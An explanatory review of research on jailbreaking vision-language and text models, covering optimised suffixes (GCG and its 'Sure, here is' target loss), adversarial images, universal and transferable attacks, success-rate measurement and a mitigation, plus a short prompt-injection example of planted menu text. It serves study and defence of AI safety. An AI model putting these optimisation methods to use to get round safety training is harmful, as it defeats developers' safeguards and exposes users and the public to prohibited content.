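# Jailbreaks of multimodal AI models through manipulated and optimised prompts

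## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and what does access to the weights change?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The input may be text, a picture, a recording or a mixture of these.

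Research on adversarial examples, inputs optimised to make a model behave wrongly, is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, dates the modern form of this research to 2013, when two groups independently showed that a numerical search could produce such inputs. The early targets were classifiers, programs that only sort inputs into categories, so a successful attack on an image classifier made it give the wrong label. Attackers can use the same search on a model that writes whole answers to try to make it produce one the developer has prohibited.

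### From a photograph to a reply

Most of the published research concerns vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the three parts of a typical model: a vision encoder, a connector (also called a "projector" or "merger") and a language model.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen table and asks how many cups are on it. The encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows. The connector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses to represent text. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), for example, an image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 784 vectors, and merging each block of four neighbours leaves 196 for the language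 model.

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model then receives a single sequence of 196 vectors from the photograph and perhaps a dozen from the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in a model called Qwen 2.5 VL, the image's vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". From this sequence, the language model computes a probability for every token that could begin the reply. It picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete.

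Real designs are more complicated than this. In Qwen3-VL, visual information also passes from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The makers of the leading commercial models keep their designs secret, so the three-part picture is certain only for open models.

Developers rarely build all three parts from scratch. The Qwen Team started with an existing vision encoder, SigLIP-2, and an existing text model, Qwen3. It first trained only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, then trained all three parts together on about two trillion more. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a different family of models that has a different encoder but also uses Qwen3 as its language model. Models with different names can therefore share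 a component and may share its weaknesses.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text plausibly, including dangerous requests. Refusals come mainly from a later stage called post-training. The developer decides which requests to prohibit and trains the model on examples of refusals to them. Usually, people or other models then compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Refusal becomes the most probable reply to inputs that resemble the training examples. The model does not check requests against a list of forbidden topics, so it may not refuse a prohibited request that differs from those examples.

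Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, which is what matters in practice.

Many deployed products add filters around the model. A separate classifier may screen the user's input before it reaches the model, and another may screen the reply before it reaches the user. An attacker then has to get past the filters as well as the model. Filters are themselves models that can be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Still, an experiment on a downloaded model without filters tests only one layer of what a commercial service may run.

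### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's restrictions. In a prompt injection, an honest user gives the model material in which a third party has planted instructions.

In a harmless case of prompt injection, a restaurant prints an instruction in very pale type at the foot of its menu, telling models to describe the soup as the best in town. When a diner photographs the menu and asks a model for a summary, the model repeats the claim. The summary breaks no rule about dangerous content, but it misleads the diner. The trick can work because the language model receives instructions and data in the same sequence, with no firm barrier between them.

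Usage varies, which causes some of the confusion. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party kind "indirect" prompt injection, and they also recognise a "direct" kind in which the user overrides the instructions of an application's designer. The techniques overlap too, since planted text can use jailbreak methods. But jailbreaks and third-party injection need different remedies, because an application can treat a stranger's menu as untrusted data and ignore any commands in it, but it has to respond to its own user's requests to be of any use.

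### Manipulated prompts and optimised prompts

Jailbreaks come in two broad families, according to how the attacker arrives at the input.

A manipulated prompt is one whose wording or form a person or another model has changed to mislead the target model. For example, suppose an AI homework tutor has been trained to give hints but never answers. A pupil who asks for the answer outright gets a hint, but one who asks for a poem that includes the answer may get it, even though anyone reading that request can see what the pupil wants.

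An optimised prompt comes out of a numerical search, and it may look like noise. The attacker first chooses a quantity that measures success, such as the probability that the model's reply begins in a certain way. A program then alters the input again and again, keeping the changes that push the quantity in the right direction. For images, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the standard targeted attack in roughly this form:

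minimise L(F(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, say a photograph of a cat, and δ is the change to its pixels. F is the model, and y is the output the attacker wants, say the caption "a toaster". L measures how far the model's actual output is from y, and ε limits the size of the change so that a person still sees an ordinary cat. In a jailbreak, y is compliance with a prohibited request. The limit ε also matters much less, because the user submits the picture and doesn't need to hide the change from another person.

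*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) matches each family with one kind of attacker, contrasting searches guided by a model's internals with the rewriting of prompts from outside. This works as a rule of thumb, but there are exceptions in both directions. Some searches test random changes and need no access to internals. Some attackers train one model to write jailbreaks for another, and use a third model, the judge, to determine which outputs count as successes. The resulting prompts are readable and belong with the manipulated kind, although a numerical search shaped the model that wrote them.

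### What the weights give an attacker

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. Someone who has the weights has white-box access, while someone who can only send inputs and see outputs, such as an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot, has black-box access.

In practice, access to the weights gives an attacker the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a small change in the input changes a chosen quantity. In the example of the cat and the toaster, a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels consists of about 600,000 numbers. With the weights, the attacker can use one backward pass through the network to find out, for all of these numbers at once, whether raising each one makes "toaster" more likely and by how much. Without the weights, an attacker using brute force would have to nudge each number separately and query the model each time to get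 the same information.

In practice, black-box attackers need far fewer queries than brute force would, because they estimate the gradient from a modest number of queries or use methods that don't require it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. However, those classifiers return a label or a score, while a chatbot returns prose, which gives an attacker much less information to guide the search. The provider can also log a black-box attacker's queries, limit their number and close the account, whereas someone who holds the weights can work in private and try as often as their hardware allows.

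Grey-box access falls between the two, with the attacker knowing part of the system. This is realistic for vision-language models because they often share components. An attacker may have the same encoder a product uses but know nothing about the rest of the system.

Someone who has a model's weights does not need a manipulated image to jailbreak it, because further training can remove its refusals. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models withstand jailbreaks, assumes that its attackers cannot do this. White-box jailbreaks are still worth studying for two reasons. They test a model or a defence against the worst case, which is the main reason Vassilev and colleagues give for analysing them. An input optimised on an open model may also work on a closed one.

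### Universality, transfer and success rate

An attack is universal if one fixed input works with many different prohibited requests. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel most photographs it is added to. A universal attack is more dangerous than an ordinary one because, once someone has made it, people with no skill can reuse it.

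An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker optimised it against. Jain and colleagues recount a harmless example from 2023, in which Dong and colleagues altered images to confuse open vision encoders and then showed the images to four commercial assistants. Google's Bard described 22% of the images wrongly, Bing 26%, GPT-4V 45% and Baidu's ERNIE 86%. Jain and colleagues say that the images "reliably" misled Bard, which overstates a 22% success rate. All four products are long out of date, but the results show that the same method can do well on one closed model and poorly on another.

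Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of prohibited requests, or of attempts, on which a judge (a person or a model) decides that the attack succeeded. The choice between requests and attempts can change the rate a lot. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 requests, the rate is 3% per attempt and 20% per request. The rate also depends on how strict the judge is.

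### Where the research is

In March 2026, Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks on multimodal models and sorted them by the attacker's aim. Twenty are about making the model give wrong answers, as with the cat and the toaster. Another 21 are about jailbreaks or other attacks on safety training, 14 about taking control of the model's behaviour, mostly by prompt injection, and 11 about tampering with its training (one study is counted twice). Only about a third of the studies are about jailbreaks, but the totals that follow include all 65.

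Of the 65 studies surveyed, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, despite extra searches for audio work. Jain and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of what researchers have studied, and caution against treating it as a measure of risk. That seems right, because nine studies are too few to show whether speech is safer or more dangerous than images.

Thirty-six studies assume a black-box attacker, 16 a white-box attacker and 4 a grey-box one, while 9 cover several levels of access. The black-box label can include attacks that use gradients. Jain and colleagues class the 2023 experiment on the four assistants as black-box because its authors could not see inside the assistants, even though they made the images by white-box optimisation on open encoders.

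The counts are also imprecise. The survey's summary table lists several papers twice, and the survey includes only peer-reviewed work in English. This excludes preprints and developers' safety reports, which contain much of the evidence on current commercial models.

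## How does white-box optimisation find text that a model fails to refuse?

Every vision-language model contains a language model, which an attacker can target with text alone. Most of the evidence on optimised text comes from text-only chatbots. The attacker usually leaves the prohibited request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens chosen by a program.

### A number to minimise

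In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) have the attacker pick the first few tokens of the reply they would like to see. The program then tries to make those tokens more probable, which it can measure with a single pass through the model. Optimising the harmfulness of the whole reply would take much more computation, because the program would have to generate a long reply token by token and then trace the gradient back through every step.

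In symbols, the program tries to minimise

L = −log p(target opening | prompt)

The prompt is the request plus the suffix, and p is the probability that the model's reply begins with the target opening, usually an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The minus sign makes the loss L small when p is large. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) write the same loss as a sum with one term per token of the opening. The two forms are equal because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

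One example is the homework tutor that gives hints but never answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 4, and the target opening is "Sure, here", which we count as three tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability without a suffix | Loss | Probability with a good suffix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
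| "," | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| "here" | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Whole opening | 0.008 | 4.828 | 0.513 | 0.667 |

The suffix cuts the loss from 4.83 to 0.67 and raises the chance that the reply opens this way from under 1% to about 51%. Most of the original loss comes from the first token, "Sure". The rest of the phrase follows fairly easily after it, so the search mainly has to make that token more likely.

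### Why a few words at the start matter so much

A model continues from its own words, so once its reply has begun "Sure, here", help is a more natural continuation than a refusal. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun with harmful text, it went on producing more without further pressure from the attacker. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode". Safety training may contribute to the weakness. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, cite earlier work showing that current training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so an attacker who controls those tokens gets past the part where the training is strongest.

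Zou and colleagues considered other targets before settling on an opening that agrees and then restates the request. A complete harmful answer is a poor target because a request has many acceptable answers, and the attacker would be forcing the model towards one that might be improbable. It would also tie the suffix to one request. A single word such as "Sure" is too short, since a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that word more probable.

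Even so, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the answer will be harmful or useful. When Carlini and colleagues got the open chatbot Vicuna to begin with an insult, it once went on to say it was kidding and politely ask how it could help. Replies that opened with agreement and then refused were common enough that Ben-Tov and colleagues gave them their own category.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They stored the prompts from each stage of a search, drew many replies to each one, and had a judge model score every reply for harm. The scores clustered roughly into refusals, replies that complied but were incomplete or beside the point, and harmful replies. As the search went on, refusals became rarer, but the replies that complied became no more harmful on average. In the tutor's case,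 the suffix would get the pupil an answer more often, but the answer would be no more likely to be right.

Beyer and colleagues saw much the same pattern with a version of the attack whose objective takes a judge's assessment of the reply into account, and they say they do not know why. The pattern therefore may not come from the original objective, which rewards only agreement.

The loss can mislead in the other direction too. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Breadth Beats Depth* that it can stay above zero for a request on which the attack already works, so a program that averages the loss over many requests may keep optimising for the easy ones. In the toy example, the tutor is already more likely than not to start with the target phrase at a loss of 0.67. In Xiao's *TACS* (2026), the loss kept falling until the end of the search, but the success rate had largely levelled off about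 70% of the way through.

### Why text is hard to search

The gradient describes only small changes, but text cannot change by small amounts. A program can only replace one token with another, such as "cat" with "dog", and each replacement is a jump in the model's internal representation. If the gradient indicates that a token's vector should move slightly in some direction, there is usually no token at the new position.

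The program also cannot try every possible suffix. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a suffix of ten tokens has about half a million possible single swaps and about 10⁴⁷ possible wordings. The program therefore uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try. The gradient's predictions are reliable only for small changes, so the program still has to run the model on each promising candidate to find its actual loss. These checks account for most of the search's computation.

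### The attacks that failed in 2023

In June 2023, the evidence suggested that safety training might protect models against this kind of search. Carlini and colleagues used two of the best existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make three models produce toxic words in a chat. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some. GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time on Vicuna.

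Vicuna might have been robust, or the searches might have been too weak to find prompts that existed. To distinguish between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions. They took pieces of text after which GPT-2 almost always produces the same next token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Then they tried up to a million short strings in front of each piece, looking for one that made the model produce a rare token instead. For example, if the text in front is "The first name [", the model may follow "Barack" with a closing bracket. Whenever brute force found such a string, they tested whether the two methods could find one too.

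ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A method that misses nine in ten known solutions cannot show that a model has no weaknesses, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failures on Vicuna were not evidence of robustness.

The puzzles used only GPT-2 and harmless outputs, so they did not show whether any text could jailbreak Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that such text existed, partly because their attacks through images had succeeded every time. They predicted that a better search over text would jailbreak models with safety training.

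### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr, introduced a better search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). In each round, the program uses the gradient to list promising swaps at every position in the suffix, measures the true loss for a sample of them, and keeps the best. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was nearly the same but chose one position before looking for a swap. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" but report that it had a surprisingly large effect.

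The researchers tested the methods on Vicuna and on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. In one task, an attack succeeded if the model output an exact harmful string. In the others, it succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at a prohibited request. They optimised a single shared suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones.

| Model and task | AutoPrompt | GCG |
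|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B: exact string | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B: request with its own suffix | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B: new requests, shared suffix | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: exact string | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: request with its own suffix | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: new requests, shared suffix | 35% | 84% |

The figures people usually quote, 88% for GCG against 25% for the older method, are for exact strings, which test fine control over the output. For ordinary jailbreaks, the older method was almost as good on Vicuna. I think this is largely because all the methods compared had the same target, an agreeable opening, but the search clearly mattered too, since GBDA had that target and succeeded on only 4% of individual requests. GCG's advantage in jailbreaking appears on Llama-2, especially with the shared suffix.

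The results supported the conjecture. Zou and colleagues also reported that some of the suffixes worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have, which is the main reason the paper became famous.

### Some suffixes are much stronger than others

GCG starts from random choices, so running it twice gives two different suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and combined each with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Although each suffix was optimised on a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

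A suffix's success rate also depends on the target model. In a smaller comparison by the same researchers, the average suffix optimised on a single request worked on 35% of requests for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% for Gemma2-2B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. They too found a few strong suffixes among many weak ones. For some requests, many suffixes worked, while for others almost none did. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been optimised for but worked on others.

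Similarity of meaning between two requests only slightly predicts whether a suffix that works on one will work on the other. It explained less than 5% of the variation in every model Ball and colleagues tested. The model's internal activity was a better predictor. Researchers can subtract a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Requests that produced weaker activity along this direction were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes that pushed the activity further away from it worked on more requests.

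Ben-Tov and colleagues traced part of how these suffixes work. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the change of speaker. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the suffix to those tokens, almost every successful jailbreak failed. When they copied the activity at those tokens from successful attempts into failed ones, most of the failed attempts succeeded. The suffix seems to work by overriding the request's influence at the point where the reply begins, and suffixes that did this more strongly tended to work on more requests (a correlation of 0.55).

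This goes beyond getting the model to say "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with the agreeable opening already written into the reply, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

They also turned the finding into a mitigation by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the fixed tokens. On a set of prompts where GCG had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama-3.1, while scores on tests of general usefulness dropped by about two percentage points or less. This is good evidence that they had found a real cause, but weaker evidence that the mitigation would work as a defence, because the suffixes were made before it existed and an attacker who knew about it could optimise against it.

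### What the search costs

A GCG attack takes more computation than the alternatives. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one step of the search takes about as much as generating 92 replies from the model, and a full search has hundreds of steps.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation different attacks need before they succeed on half of a set of requests. GCG needed about 20 trillion arithmetic operations per request on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and about 400 trillion, 20 times as many, on the version with 7 billion. Ready-made rewordings of the request, which use no gradient, needed 8 trillion on the smaller model and 23 trillion on the larger one. They were also more successful on the larger model, at 94% against 73%.

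This comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, while Zou and colleagues had let theirs run for 500, so the results cover only the beginning of a search. GCG also doesn't need much computing time in absolute terms. A run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

White-box search takes more computing power on larger models. *Heads of Security* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, applied a more recent white-box search to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The researchers gave each attack 50 times the computing budget they had allowed for a 20-billion-parameter model, and had enough compute for only 20 test cases. The search succeeded on 12 of them (60%) when the model had no added defence. Planting instructions in a document is a different task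 from getting past a refusal, so this success rate is weak evidence about jailbreaks, but the computing demands should be similar in kind.

An attacker may not need to run a full search each time. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports that a generator trained on existing suffixes can produce new ones in a fraction of a second. The attacker can also reuse a shared suffix from one search for any number of requests.

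### How reliable is it?

Published success rates for plain GCG vary widely, even on the same model. For a single shared suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 84% on new requests, Xiao reported 30.8%, and Xiao and colleagues reported an average of 43.7% over three runs. The later experiments used another benchmark, an automatic judge and a smaller search, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Both also used plain GCG as the baseline for a modified search that does much better, so there was little reason to optimise the baseline fully. The low figures are best read as what the 2023 method achieves with a small search, not as an upper limit on what an attacker with access to the weights can do.

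Najmuldeen and Mousavi study models that can stop computing early to save time. For comparison, they ran a short GCG search on two complete models. It succeeded on 44% and 54% of requests from two benchmarks for a Llama-2-7B model, and on 28% of both for a Llama-3-8B model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), another study of planted instructions, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B 61.3% of the time with suffixes made for one task and 47.5% of the time with universal ones.

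Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Most studies draw one reply per prompt. Beyer and colleagues compared this with counting a success if any of 50 replies was harmful. GCG's success rate rose from 37% to 79% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 20% to 87% on Gemma 3 1B, so Gemma looked safer than Llama on a single reply but less safe over 50. The 50-reply rate is more relevant to an attacker who can press "regenerate", and the single-reply rate to someone who wants a prompt that works every time.

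### Newer open models

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues ran GCG on three newer open models and used GPT-4o to judge the results. On a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Requests for harmful code succeeded more often on GPT-OSS-20B, at 12.3%. A cruder test, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave rates of 93.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama.

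Larger models do seem to resist a short search better, though size hardly helped against the ready-made rewordings. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of model from one family, and GCG's success fell from 99% at half a billion parameters to 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion. Tan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but their experiment can't really establish this, because the three models come from different developers, with different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also kept the search small to save computation, which probably reduced its success most on the largest model.

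More safety training doesn't always help. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, but raised it from 36% to 67% for GCG. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which consisted of adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens that no person would write.

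## Why are images and sound easier to optimise than text?

A program that optimises text has to swap whole tokens and check whether each swap helped. Images and recordings are made of numbers that a program can raise or lower slightly. The gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well, so the program can follow it.

### Following the gradient

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue. These values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so strictly speaking they are discrete, like text. But neighbouring values are so close together that a program can treat the scale as continuous and round at the end, whereas words such as "cat" and "dog" have no comparable scale between them.

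Suppose the attacker wants to lower the loss L, which falls as an agreeable opening becomes more likely. For small changes to the image,

change in L ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where δ₁ is the change to the first number in the image and g₁ is the slope of the loss with respect to that number, and so on for all n numbers. The program moves each number in whichever direction makes its term negative.

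In an invented example, the colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and every slope has a size of 0.001. Moving one number by a single level (1/255) lowers the loss by about 0.000004. Moving all 150,528 numbers by one level lowers it by about 0.59, and a person would not notice the difference. If the slopes stayed constant, about seven of these steps would lower the loss by 4.16, as much as a good suffix did in the earlier example of the homework tutor. But the slopes change as the image changes, so the program recalculates the gradient after every step and usually needs many more steps.

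Each step also takes less computation than a step in a text search. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024), each step of image optimisation took one forward and one backward pass through the model. Each step of their GCG text search took one backward pass and 512 forward passes, nearly all of them to check candidate token swaps.

### The size of the search space

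Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. With 256 levels for each of 150,528 numbers, there are

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

possible images. In MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, an image of this size takes up 32 positions in the language model's input. If an attacker fills the same 32 positions with words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are

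(10⁴)^32 = 10^128

possible texts.

A larger space helps a search because it is likely to contain more inputs that work and offers more directions to move in. A text search can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves. An image with 150,528 numbers to adjust is more likely to have some small change that still lowers the loss.

The count alone doesn't prove that a search will succeed, though. If the software crops a wide border off every image before the encoder receives it, for example, the border's pixels hugely increase the number of possible images but don't help the attacker. Many of the 10^362,507 images are also nearly indistinguishable to the model, and no program could try more than a tiny fraction of either space. Only an experiment can show whether any images work and whether the gradient leads to them.

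Images can also produce vectors that text cannot. Text can only supply the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary, while an image can produce any vector that the encoder and connector can output, including one between the vectors for two words.

### The first image attacks

Carlini and colleagues also tested images in the 2023 paper in which their text attacks mostly failed. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make the model's reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tried: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The best text attack had succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model that both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 use.

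The size of the change needed differed between models. Carlini and colleagues measured it as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by these figures the other models needed changes only about 3 to 4.5 times as large. They do not know why the models differ.

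"Success" meant only that the chosen toxic word appeared somewhere in the output. The text attacks had to meet the same standard, so comparing the two is reasonable, but the 100% rate measures control over a few words, not how useful the answers were to someone planning harm. When Carlini and colleagues tried some requests by hand, one altered image got a model to answer a question about getting away with murder, but they called the advice "rather poor".

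### One image for many kinds of request

Qi and colleagues wanted a universal image. They collected 66 hateful sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce them. They used no requests in the optimisation. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, generated ten replies to each and judged the replies by hand.

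They made several images. Some had to stay close to a photograph of a panda, while one could have any pixel values. They also optimised a 32-token text for the same objective. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 complied.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Unrestricted image | Strongest image for this type | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
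| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 24.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The results for disinformation and violence are surprising because the 66 sentences used to optimise the image were about neither. The image made the model more willing to comply in general, not just more likely to produce text like those sentences.

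However, MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it already complied with about half of the requests in these two categories when given an ordinary image. The last category is also very small, with only three requests, judging by the percentages.

A larger automated test supports this. Qi and colleagues used 1,225 text openings known to draw toxic continuations, and counted the replies that a classifier marked as toxic in any of six ways. The toxic share rose from 34.8% with an ordinary image to 66.0% with the unrestricted optimised image. They also attacked a version of LLaVA built on the more thoroughly trained Llama-2-Chat. Its toxic share rose from 9.2% without an attack to 52.3% with the strongest image optimised on it. The safety training had made the model's replies much less toxic on ordinary inputs, but the model was still easy to attack.

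### Why would hateful sentences unlock other requests?

Qi and colleagues explain the effect by comparing it with prompt tuning, a way of adapting a model to a new task without changing its weights. In one common form, a developer puts a few adjustable vectors in front of the user's text and optimises them on examples of the task. A developer who tuned them on a few dozen polite letters, for example, might get a model that also writes politely about subjects the letters didn't cover. Research has found that prompt tuning can work about as well as retraining the model.

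An optimised image also puts adjustable vectors in front of the user's text. On this account, the 66 sentences are examples of how a jailbroken model behaves, and the model generalises from them to other kinds of bad behaviour. The results fit this explanation, which motivated the attack, but Qi and colleagues did not test it separately. For example, they did not check whether the image changes the model's internal activity as retraining on the sentences would.

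### How fair was the comparison with text?

The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was still weaker. Its loss stayed higher than that of even the most tightly restricted image attack. It made MiniGPT-4 comply with requests about violence less often than an ordinary image did.

Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees an advantage for images, and that better text search might narrow the gap. They used AutoPrompt for their text search. GCG, which appeared only weeks later, was far better at making Vicuna output exact strings. Raising the probability of 66 particular sentences requires similarly fine control, so part of the gap they found probably comes from using a weaker text search.

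### Later open models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of optimised images. It covered more than 40 open models, some of which used Llama 3, Gemma or Mistral as their language model. Optimising an image against a model always produced a jailbreak for that model, and took fewer than 500 steps whether or not the language model had been through safety training. A single image could be optimised to jailbreak eight models at once in about the same number of steps as for one, but these images rarely worked on models outside the group.

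Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter test than looking for a toxic word. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score the replies for being both harmful and helpful to the person asking. In some experiments, the attacked model scored about 87.5%, while similar models scored roughly 15% to 30% without an attack. But these were research models. Most joined a ready-made language model to a ready-made encoder, and any safety training came from the language model. The result doesn't show how well a model would resist if its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests that come with images.

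Making a model bigger may not protect it much. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which neither a higher input resolution nor a larger language model made several open models more robust to altered images. The study covered altered images in general, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

An attacker who has the model's weights may gain little over one who only disguises the request. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on a contest in attacking multimodal models, includes one team's results on Qwen-VL-7B. White-box optimisation alone succeeded on 72.8% of inputs, and a disguised prompt with no optimisation succeeded on 64.6%.

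Optimised images don't always do better than optimised text. *FORCE* (2025) compared GCG suffixes with images on five open models. The suffixes succeeded more often on LLaVA-1.6 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and the best image attack succeeded more often on the other three. On the two newest models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no attack succeeded more than 13% of the time. All the suffixes came from a search on a separate text model, Mistral-7B, so the results mostly measure transfer. They don't show how well Llama-3.2 or Qwen2.5-VL would resist attacks optimised on their own weights.

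Some recent reports are about old models. In *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (June 2026) warned businesses that optimised images had nearly doubled the number of harmful replies from AI models. The article names only one model, BLIP-2, which dates from early 2023.

### Images that become tokens

Some models turn images into discrete tokens, as they do with text. Rando and colleagues studied one such family, Meta's Chameleon, which represents each image as 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every token the same, while a slightly larger one can switch a token to another. The gradient therefore doesn't reach the pixels, even though there are just as many possible images. This is good evidence that continuity matters separately from the number of possible images.

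Rando and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the tokeniser smoothly, so that they could calculate a gradient through the imitation instead. They tried two versions on 80 harmful requests, with a new image for each request. One version imitated the choice of token, and the other skipped tokens and passed vectors straight to the language model.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the imitation in place | With the real tokeniser |
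|---|---|---|
| Image, imitating the choice of token | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, skipping tokens | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG text | – | 63.8% |

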